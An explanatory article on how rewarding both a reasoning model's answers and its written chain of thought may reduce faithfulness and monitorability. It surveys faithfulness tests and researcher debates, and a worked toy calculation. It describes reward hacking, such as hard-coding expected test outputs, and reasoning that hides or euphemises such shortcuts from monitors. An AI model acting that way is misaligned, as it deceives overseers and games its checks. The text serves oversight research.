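# Why rewarding both the reasoning and the answer may make a model's chain of thought less faithful

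## What are outcome-based and process-based feedback, and when is a chain of thought faithful?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Since 2024 the leading developers have released reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. This working is called the chain of thought. It raises scores on hard problems, and people can read it to try to learn how the model reached its answer. How far they can trust it depends partly on how the model was trained. Developers can reward a model for its answers, its written reasoning, or both. In January 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that rewarding both is less safe than rewarding answers alone.

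In the notation of Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model M takes a question x, samples a reasoning text c, and then samples an answer y from the question and the reasoning together:

$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$

To sample each token, the model computes a probability for every candidate and the software draws one according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different reasoning on different runs. The second expression contains the question x as well as the reasoning c, so the model can still use the question when it answers, and nothing in the set-up forces it to use the reasoning.

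In reinforcement learning, we sample several attempts at a question from the model. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a very simple version. They drew 96 attempts at each grade-school word problem, kept those that ended in the right number, and trained the model to imitate them. They did this five times. Many training methods also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

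The update raises the probability of the whole text, including the reasoning, even when the grader checked only the final answer. Answer-only reward therefore still shapes the reasoning, but only through whether it led to rewarded answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare reasoning trained this way to the model's internal activations, because nobody grades the reasoning directly, so it may contain things that a grader would penalise in an answer.

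### One problem, graded twice

Outcome-based feedback is reward that the grader computes from the final answer or result alone. Process-based feedback is reward, or any other training signal, that depends on the content of the reasoning steps. An algebra problem from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, serves to show the difference. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Here are two made-up attempts:

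| Step | Attempt A | Step label | Attempt B | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | correct | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | correct |
| 2 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | correct | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | correct |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 7 | wrong | 5x = 6x − 14 | correct |
| 4 | x = 14 | none | x = −14 | wrong |
| Outcome reward | 1 | | 0 | |

Attempt A drops a factor of 2 in the third line but still reaches 14, the correct answer, because a second error cancels the first. A grader that checks only the answer gives it full reward. Attempt B is sound until a sign error at the end, so the same grader gives it no reward. Step labels show where each attempt goes wrong. The last step of A has no label because Lightman and colleagues stop labeling at the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues track cases like A separately with the trace error rate, which is the share of solutions with a right answer that contain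 at least one wrong step.

Mixed feedback means training in which the same model receives reward for both its answers and its written reasoning.

The most obvious form of process feedback is a person labelling each step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels of "positive", "negative" or "neutral" on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelling by hand is expensive, and *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that most automatic substitutes need the correct final answers in advance. So developers usually train a process reward model, a second model that predicts the step labels and can grade any number of new solutions. Lightman and colleagues' model scores a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step is correct. Four steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.81, but if one of them is 0.05 instead, the score falls to 0.04. These grades are only predictions,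 and a model in training can find texts that fool the grader. For that reason, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes programmed checks on each step.

A reward model can also be trained on final-answer labels alone. It is usually called "outcome-supervised", which is misleading because it still takes the reasoning steps as input when it scores an attempt. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that such a model's scores agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. A model trained against this reward model is therefore rewarded for how its reasoning reads.

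Process supervision can also reward the content or style of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues include rewards for reasoning that is shorter, keeps to a certain style or contains nothing offensive. Uesato and colleagues also count training a model to imitate human-written solutions as process-based, since the model learns to reproduce approved steps as well as approved answers. When developers train a model on example reasoning before reinforcement learning, the first stage is called a warm start.

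### Faithful, legible, monitorable

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI argued for process feedback partly on the grounds that it trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. But the reasoning people endorse may not be the reasoning that produced the answer, and three terms help distinguish the two.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. It differs from correctness. The algebra in Attempt A above is wrong, but if the model did lose the factor of 2, the text faithfully records that mistake. A grader who sees only the text can judge whether a step is right but cannot tell whether the model used it.

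Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4. Reasoning that is confused or irrelevant to the answer can still get a full score. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the same answer.

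A chain of thought can be legible but unfaithful. Suppose a biology question includes the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model picks C without the remark and B with it, but it justifies B with a clear paragraph of biology that never mentions the professor. Reasoning can also be faithful but hard to read. Suppose a model has to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34, and writes only "181 972 123 733 004 854 294". These are the running totals with their digits reversed. Few readers would recognize them, but the record is faithful if the model computes each total from the one before.

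Faithfulness and legibility tend to go together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone also raised legibility scores, by 1.5 points on average. But even when text is fluent, a reader may be unable to tell which parts matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each point in its solution to a geometry problem and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. At two steps, the model had remarked in nearly identical words that it might have made an error. One of these remarks raised the chance of reaching that answer, which was correct, from about 52% to about 94%, while the other made no difference.

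Monitorability is how well someone reading the reasoning can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour, so it depends on the reader and the property. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readability and faithfulness as separate conditions for it, and add that the reasoning must give a monitor information that the model's actions alone would not. People most want to detect reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might recognise the test cases and print the expected outputs without solving the problem. Such an unintended route to a rewarded answer is called a shortcut, and it is disclosed if the reasoning mentions it and hidden if it does not.

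### Three ways to test for faithfulness

Every test of faithfulness is indirect, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a chain of reasoning and compare it with the written chain of thought. Hase and Potts (2026) sort the existing tests into three types in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

One way to test faithfulness is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working, it continued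 to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using the text. On three sets of school science questions, however, the model mostly did not use its reasoning, which changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the truncation test into a single number. They cut the reasoning after each of its T tokens, record the probability $p_k$ that the model gives its eventual answer after only k of them, and average the distance from the probability with the full text:

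$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before the reasoning as after it.

A changed answer shows that the text affected the answer, but not that the text means what a reader takes it to mean. The reversed running totals would pass the test, and so would a code hidden in the wording of ordinary sentences. Lanham and colleagues included the rewording test to check for such a code, and found no sign of one because accuracy barely changed. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model that can do a sum without writing may still write down the steps it took.

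A second approach is to plant a hint. The experimenter adds something like the professor's opinion, keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava ran this on three small models with three kinds of hint, and at least 80% of the switched answers came with no mention. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, since sampling is random. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for that by comparing how often the model gives the target answer with the hint ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$). At least a fraction

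$R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$

of the hinted answers must owe something to the hint. If a model picks B 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without, R is two thirds. If its reasoning mentions the hint in only one sixth of its B answers, it discloses at most a quarter of what it should.

The hint test covers only the influence that the experimenter planted. Zaman and Srivastava also object that it counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any text must leave out most of what happened inside the model. They sampled many reasoning texts per question and looked for at least one that mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, one model's chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once rose to close to 90%, but more samples hardly helped with hints in the formatting. Their objection therefore seems right for the professor hint and much weaker for the formatting hints. It matters less for a monitor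 that reads a single text, since the warning is missing whether the reasoning is unfaithful or only incomplete.

In the third family, a reader sees a question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts what the model will answer when the question changes. This is called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judges an explanation by whether it supports predictions about inputs the reader has not seen, and whether those predictions are right. Hase and Potts use a language model as the reader and compare it with a second reader given the answer without the reasoning. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a single predictor, before and after it sees the explanation. A good reader can often guess the new answer without the explanation, so only the difference between the two results counts in the explanation's favour.

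That difference can be zero or negative. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models' explanations of their own odd behaviour gave five readers no help beyond what the transcript gave. After training, the explanations helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Even a text that lets readers predict a model's answers well can omit a hint that influenced those answers, and two quite different computations can give the same answers on every input tested.

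The tests also give conflicting results. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test in Zaman and Srivastava's study passed another test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on one alteration test and then measured their scores on others. Scores on a test they had not trained for improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, which is less often than one would expect if the tests all measured the same quantity. A claim that a training method "improves faithfulness" should therefore name the test used.

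### Writing from need and writing from habit

Why should the written reasoning reflect the computation at all? Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, necessity and propensity.

Some calculations require a chain of thought because of how the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, works. It passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore go through the text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper limits on the longest run of elementary operations a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 1B,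 the limit is 4,370 + 8 log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text's length adds only eight operations. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the limit at the maximum text length is 11,662. Designs that carry hidden states forward from token to token have no such limit, because the number of consecutive operations they can perform grows with the length of the text.

Depth sets an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, and a model can learn to do more within that limit. Lanham and colleagues found that the written working in addition problems changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and could do a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought.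 Yet *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If both statements are true, the range of tasks that need written reasoning can shrink considerably without a much deeper network.

Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain of thought may omit something that influenced the answer and that a monitor would want to know. Bürger and colleagues gave models hard medical diagnoses and looked only at answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but this influence almost never appeared in the written reasoning. A model may need text to work through the laboratory values but still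 be able to take the patient's sex into account in a single pass through its layers.

The rest of the reasoning comes from propensity, meaning the model could skip it but writes it down anyway. Models learn from human text, in which people often explain themselves, and they tend to do the same. Much of what monitors catch may depend on this habit. Korbak and colleagues could not say how much, and they note that the usual faithfulness tests do not separate propensity from necessity. The distinction matters for training because reward can change a habit. A model that writes a step only from habit can stop without losing reward, while a model that needs to write the step to get the answer will lose reward if it stops.

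## Why did process-based feedback once look safer, and who objected to mixing it with outcomes?

Early writing on the subject described outcome-based feedback as the danger. A system rewarded only for results may get them by means nobody would approve of, so grading the means looked like the obvious remedy.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit that was building an AI research assistant, argued for process-based feedback in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). *Thoughts on process-based supervision* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote in favour of the same idea, credited it mainly to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback.

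One of Ought's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. A model could similarly answer a question such as "would iron supplements help me?" by searching for studies, checking whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discarding the weak ones and summarising the rest. People can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

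Ought claimed two advantages for this approach. It works on tasks where outcome data is scarce or arrives too late, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades. It also leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. If tampering with a sensor is an easier way to raise the measured result than doing the job, enough optimisation on that result will produce tampering.

Stuhlmüller and Byun were not alarmed by mixing the two. They expected most real systems to fall somewhere between purely process-based and purely outcome-based, and thought the world would probably be "in good shape" if powerful systems were largely process-based with a little outcome-based optimisation. But they warned that training all the parts of a system together on one overall score "messes with the meaning of the components". Their example was MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess. One of its networks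 looks like a model of the game, but training only requires the networks to work well together, so this one need not represent the board in a way a person could interpret. Kokotajlo's later objection is similar, since it also concerns what happens to the meaning of an intermediate step when training rewards it for something else.

In Ought's design, each component does one step and passes its output to the next. If the summarising component receives only the extracts, it has to base its summary on them. A single model writing a chain of thought isn't limited to its written steps in this way, because it can still see the question when it answers. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of the reasoning happens in the network's activations, and that the written version need not represent it "except in strictly modular approaches". So the safety argument became weaker when people applied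 it to a single model's reasoning instead of a modular system.

In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* compared outcome-based training to trial and error and process-based training to lessons from an expert coach. Anthropic expected people to keep understanding each step a model took, because the model would have to justify the step to them. The model would not be rewarded for succeeding by obscure or harmful means, and graders could penalise it for deceiving people or acquiring resources along the way. The company thought that limiting training to process-oriented learning might be the simplest way to ease many safety problems. It also wanted to understand when mixing the two kinds of feedback causes trouble. The question matters because these benefits depend on using process feedback alone. Once a model is also rewarded for results, it can again be rewarded for succeeding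 by harmful means if the grader does not notice them.

Uesato and colleagues also argued that process-based feedback removes an incentive for tampering. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for a user's total satisfaction over many conversations. It could raise that total by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action on its own merits, the later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase the reward for the nudge. The nudging could still happen, but training would not select for it. However, process-based feedback requires people to understand the task. A developer can optimise a chip layout for area and power consumption without knowing how to design one, but grading the individual design choices takes an expert.

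### Two experiments on maths problems

The same paper compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned from final answers alone, starting from a prompt with five worked examples. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process-based feedback. At test time each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions per model that had reached the right answer. The main results from Uesato and colleagues were:

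| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then final answers | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only | reward model (answer labels) | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | reward model (answer labels) | 14.8% | 4.4% |
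| Imitation | reward model (step labels) | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward-model scores (answer labels) | same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward-model scores (step labels) | same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

A model trained only on final answers got almost as many problems right as one trained on full solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But it made more mistakes in the reasoning behind its correct answers. The error rates are approximate because the raters often disagreed. The rates in the first two rows fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters marked it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

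Several of these models received mixed feedback, and their results made combining process and outcome feedback look like a good idea. Adding answer reward after imitation raised the rate of wrong steps from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The study's lowest error rates, 12.7% and 3.4%, also came from a mixture, in which the model first imitated human solutions and then trained on scores from a reward model that read its reasoning.

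The raters, however, were judging correctness, not faithfulness. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly answered 12, but wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". That sentence is nonsense and counts as an error, but the model may well have used the sums in the text. Conversely, a model that had learned to write a tidy solution around an answer it already had would do very well on this measure.

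Uesato and colleagues also thought that maths makes outcome feedback look better than it would in other domains. Bad steps in a maths problem usually lead to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards good steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can earn more reward, as when an assistant manipulates a user into giving it a higher rating.

Lightman and colleagues made the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model and many more labels. They trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers. A fixed version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a harder set of maths problems. Each reward model picked the solution it rated highest for each problem, and a program checked the final answer. The step-trained model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, and its lead over the answer-trained model widened as the number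 of solutions to choose from grew. On 234 newer questions from science exams and maths contests, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have explained the gap. So the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which the large step-trained model labelled in place of humans. Step labels still gave better results. The researchers suggested that the 2022 study had found little difference in final answers because it used few step labels. In their own data, too, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels.

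Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision was "inherently safer", because it rewards a good chain of thought directly, and that it carried a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for safety, so a negative one means that the supposedly safer method also performed better. Their experiments support the claim about performance but do not test the claim about safety, because the researchers deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores. They therefore could not see what a model does to its reasoning when the reasoning itself earns reward.

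Other researchers have since trained models on such scores. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model that optimises these scores directly can exploit flaws in the grader and earn more reward without reasoning any better. A model can therefore game a measure of its steps, even though process feedback, as Ought argued, leaves no outcome measure to game.

### Kidd, Kokotajlo and the mixture

By January 2025 OpenAI had announced o1 and o3, two models whose scores rose when they reasoned for longer. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, discussed this in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kidd was unsure whether future models would get more reinforcement learning, but thought it would be somewhat worrying if they did, because in many accounts of how AI could go wrong, heavy reinforcement learning first teaches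 a system to seek power. But he thought reinforcement learning on chains of thought was largely process-based, and therefore safer as long as people could read the process. He called the change weakly good news.

Kokotajlo disagreed in a comment. He expected the training to be "in significant part outcome-based", and he thought mixing the two kinds of feedback was less safe than using outcomes alone, because it makes the chain of thought less faithful. He explained that process feedback trains the reasoning to look nice. Without it, the text can take whatever form best carries information from the model's earlier writing to its later writing, and the hope is that people can read it fairly easily, including any troubling thoughts. A model whose reasoning has to look nice may learn euphemisms that carry the same information without alarming anyone.

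Kidd then added a note to the post saying that he no longer believed reinforcement learning on chains of thought straightforwardly amounts to process supervision, and that he now thought more of it would be bad for safety. He accepted Kokotajlo's description of the training but did not mention the claim about mixtures. Kokotajlo's description seems to have been right. Six months later, Korbak and colleagues wrote that reasoning models rely heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning. Kidd's original mistake was easy to make because this training reshapes the reasoning even when the reward comes only from the answer.

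Some feedback is also hard to classify as process-based or outcome-based. A commenter in the same thread pointed to rStar-Math, a system that scores each step by how likely it is to lead to a right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that graders often have to work this way for models that act in the world, since there is no clear standard for a correct single action. Each step's score depends on results, so it rewards useful steps more than presentable ones. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore weaker here, though a step's wording can still mislead a learned grader that reads it.

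Another commenter separated faithfulness from legibility. They argued that process feedback tends to reduce faithfulness because it rewards a certain kind of reasoning whatever the result. Outcome feedback tends to increase faithfulness, because the model does better when it uses what it has already written, but it also tends to reduce legibility, because the model may discover strategies that people do not recognise. Combining the two reduces legibility further, since the model is then rewarded for disguising those strategies. The commenter thought the combined effect on faithfulness could go either way, depending on the details.

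This differs from Kokotajlo's view that the mixture lowers faithfulness, and euphemisms show the difference. A coding model might plan to print the expected test outputs but write that it will "handle the known cases directly". If it needs that note to carry out the plan, altering the note would alter the code. The reader has missed the plan, but one could fairly call that a failure of legibility rather than faithfulness. If the model can carry out the plan without a note, it may not mention the plan at all. The reasoning then leaves out the real cause of the answer, which is a loss of faithfulness by any definition. Both cases make the shortcut harder to catch, but a researcher who only alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes would not detect the euphemism.

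In March 2025 a commenter on *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a post about OpenAI's research, wrote that, as a general rule, developers should not mix process and outcome feedback, though each can be fine alone. The commenter added that process feedback is fine only if training reinforces each step independently of later ones, as in a method called MONA. Otherwise a model can take a step because it sets up high process rewards later, which allows reward hacking over several steps again. Anthropic's hope that process-oriented training would not reward harmful routes to success depends on a similar condition.

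### The argument over what people used to believe

Korbak's coauthors on the July 2025 monitorability paper came from several sides of this debate. They included Bowen Baker, who had worked on the 2023 study that called process supervision inherently safer, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the 2022 comparison. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo were also coauthors.

In the online discussion that followed, one commenter recalled that a couple of years earlier the consensus among safety researchers had favoured process-based over outcome-based reinforcement learning. The commenter attributed the change to three things: outcome-based training had performed better, it had not yet produced the opaque reasoning that people feared, and models mostly disclosed their frequent reward hacking in their chains of thought, as long as nobody trained against those disclosures. The commenter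 doubted that a rule against optimising the chain of thought would last any longer than the earlier preference had, once breaking it became useful enough.

Shah remembered it differently. Many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid process-based training for safety reasons, to keep optimisation pressure off the chain of thought, and Shah had argued with Kokotajlo about it. At Google DeepMind, perhaps five to ten people out of thousands had been keen on process-based training for safety. Kokotajlo similarly recalled that some safety researchers had tried to oppose outcome-based training, but most had not. On this account, there was never much of a consensus against it. A handful of papers and one company statement from 2022 and 2023 suggest otherwise, but they are a poor guide to what most researchers thought.

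Shah still favoured process-based training. He did not object to outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers. He cared much more about long tasks whose results are hard to judge, where an outcome reward gives a model more time and more ways to influence its own score. He thought it was still an open question whether developers would use outcome rewards on such tasks, since reasoning models had existed for only about a year.

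Kokotajlo thought process and outcome feedback were worth exploring separately, but he objected to combining them. He also expected that models trained only on process feedback would not be competitive. If he is right, developers who start with process feedback will be tempted to add outcome rewards to catch up, and will end up with the mixture he warned against. Shah's proposal therefore depends on whether process-based training can perform well enough on long tasks without outcome rewards.

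In the joint paper, Korbak and colleagues warn that supervising the reasoning may make it less faithful, but they also find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision could improve alignment substantially. They write that if the improvement were dramatic and the loss of monitorability small, developers might decide that the loss was justified. A developer would need evidence of the improvement from outside the chain of thought, because the same training could have taught the model to write more reassuring reasoning. The paper does not settle what kinds and amounts of pressure a chain of thought can take before monitorability suffers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training aimed explicitly at monitorability can increase it.

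## How can rewarding the reasoning text separate it from the computation?

Kokotajlo made his objection in a few sentences of a forum comment, but it is definite enough to turn into mathematics. As before, x is a question, c the reasoning and y the answer. Call the model in training π and the model it started from π₀. Under mixed feedback, training looks for the π that maximises

$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{out}}(y) + \lambda R_{\text{proc}}(c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$

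The expectation is an average over questions and the model's attempts at them. R_out scores the answer, and R_proc scores the reasoning text. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the reasoning score counts, and β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the model's probabilities close to their starting values.

When λ is 0, the reasoning earns reward only through the answer it leads to. A coding model that writes "the tests cover only five inputs, so I can return those five outputs" loses no reward for writing this, and it gains reward if the note helps it pass the tests. When λ is above 0, the grader also scores the wording of the reasoning, and a grader that penalizes cheating will give that sentence a lower score.

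The process term can score something other than cheating. Korbak and colleagues suspect that even a penalty on length could make a model leave out important steps. Adding two scores together isn't unusual either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If that reward model reads the agent's reasoning, the agent is being trained on the objective above.

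Setting λ to 0 does not remove all pressure on the reasoning text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how a model trained to give safe-looking answers may start to make its reasoning look safe too. The arithmetic below omits this effect to isolate what the process term adds.

### Three ways to attempt a coding task

In a hypothetical programming task with weak tests, an honest program passes only half the tests because the problem is hard, while a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs passes them all. A second language model grades the reasoning and gives full marks unless it finds a mention of cheating.

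The model makes three kinds of attempt. In the intended method, it plans a real algorithm and writes it. In the disclosed shortcut, it writes that it will return the expected outputs, and does so. In the hidden shortcut, its reasoning describes a sensible algorithm, but the code contains a table of expected outputs. The numbers are invented:

| Attempt | Starting probability | Outcome reward | Process reward | Sum (λ = 1) |
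|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended method | 60% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Disclosed shortcut | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden shortcut | 10% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The hidden shortcut ties with the disclosed shortcut for the highest outcome reward and with the intended method for the highest process reward. It scores higher than both only when the developer adds the two rewards together.

### What a single update does

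The training algorithm samples a group of attempts at a question and subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. The difference is the attempt's advantage, A. In the version that Yan and Hewitt (2026) use in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the weights then move in the direction

$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(z_{i,t} \mid x, z_{i,<t})\right]$

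Here $z_{i,t}$ is token t of attempt i, counting the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text. The gradient of log π is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. (The formula leaves out the KL penalty, which adds a pull back towards π₀.) The advantage carries no index t, so it multiplies every token in the attempt equally, from the first word of the reasoning to the last character of the code. Yan and Hewitt reward only the output, so in their experiments λ is 0. With a process reward as well, the advantage splits into two parts:

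$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_i^{\text{proc}}$

Suppose a group of ten attempts happens to match the starting probabilities, with six intended methods, three disclosed shortcuts and one hidden shortcut. The average outcome reward is 0.7 and the average process reward is also 0.7, which gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Outcome reward only | Process reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended method | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
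| Disclosed shortcut | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Hidden shortcut | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

In one attempt, the model writes that it will return the expected outputs. Rewarding only the outcome makes that sentence more likely, because the attempt passed the tests, but rewarding the reasoning as well makes it less likely, even though the test results are the same. The update toward the hidden shortcut is twice as large under both rewards as it would be under either one alone.

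The process score also multiplies the updates for the answer tokens, even though the process grader never reads the answer. On average this has no effect, because the model finishes its reasoning before it starts the answer. The process score is therefore the same whichever answer follows, and its pushes towards the different possible answers add up to zero. As a result, both scores affect the updates for the reasoning tokens, but on average only the outcome score affects those for the answer tokens.

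### Where training ends up

If training ran all the way to the optimum of J, we could calculate the final probabilities directly. Suppose an attempt of type i has starting probability $q_i$, final probability $p_i$ and total reward $r_i$. For each type, consider the quantity

$r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/q_i)$

This is its reward less a charge for how far its probability has moved. If one type had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise J. So at the optimum all the values are equal, and solving for $p_i$ gives

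$p_i = \dfrac{q_i \, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j \, e^{r_j/\beta}}$

An attempt's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an attempt's relative probability by e², or about 7.4. *The behavioral selection model* compares this kind of selection to Bayesian updating, which multiplies a starting belief by the weight of the evidence.

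Under both rewards, the intended method has weight 0.60 × e³ = 12.05, the disclosed shortcut 0.30 × e² = 2.22 and the hidden shortcut 0.10 × e⁴ = 5.46. These add up to 19.73, so the hidden shortcut ends at 5.46/19.73, or 28%. The same calculation for each kind of training gives:

| Training | Intended method | Disclosed shortcut | Hidden shortcut | All shortcuts | Share of shortcuts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
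| None (starting model) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| Outcome reward only | 36% | 48% | 16% | 64% | 75% |
| Process reward only | 81% | 5% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| Both | 61% | 11% | 28% | 39% | 29% |

The outcome reward encourages the model to take shortcuts, and the process reward discourages it from mentioning them. Hidden shortcuts are most common when both rewards are used together.

From the first row to the last, the true rate of shortcuts falls from 40% of attempts to 39%, but the rate a developer would measure by reading the reasoning falls from 30% to 11%. Nearly all of this apparent improvement comes from shortcuts that the model no longer mentions.

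The process reward reduces disclosure with or without the outcome reward, which is why the last column contains 29% twice. But the model uses fewer shortcuts under the process reward alone than under both rewards, because without the outcome reward a shortcut has no advantage over honest work. This supports the view that each kind of feedback can be tolerable alone, though a developer who relied on reading the reasoning would still miss most of the remaining shortcuts.

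A larger λ removes mentions of the shortcut but not the shortcut itself. At λ = 2, disclosed shortcuts fall below 2% and hidden ones reach 31%. Raising λ further has almost no effect, because the process grader gives hidden shortcuts and honest work the same score.

A smaller β means a weaker penalty, which lets training move the model further. At β = 0.25, the hidden shortcut takes 54% under both rewards, compared with 21% under outcome reward alone. As β approaches zero, training with both rewards leaves only hidden shortcuts, while outcome reward alone leaves three disclosed shortcuts for every hidden one, the same ratio as at the start. Light training with both rewards looks good, since at β = 1 the intended method rises from 60% to 63% and all shortcuts together fall to 37%. With weaker penalties, the hidden shortcut starts to displace the intended method as well as the disclosed shortcut.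 A developer who tested both rewards in a short training run could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a long one.

### Clean reasoning becomes more common but no more informative

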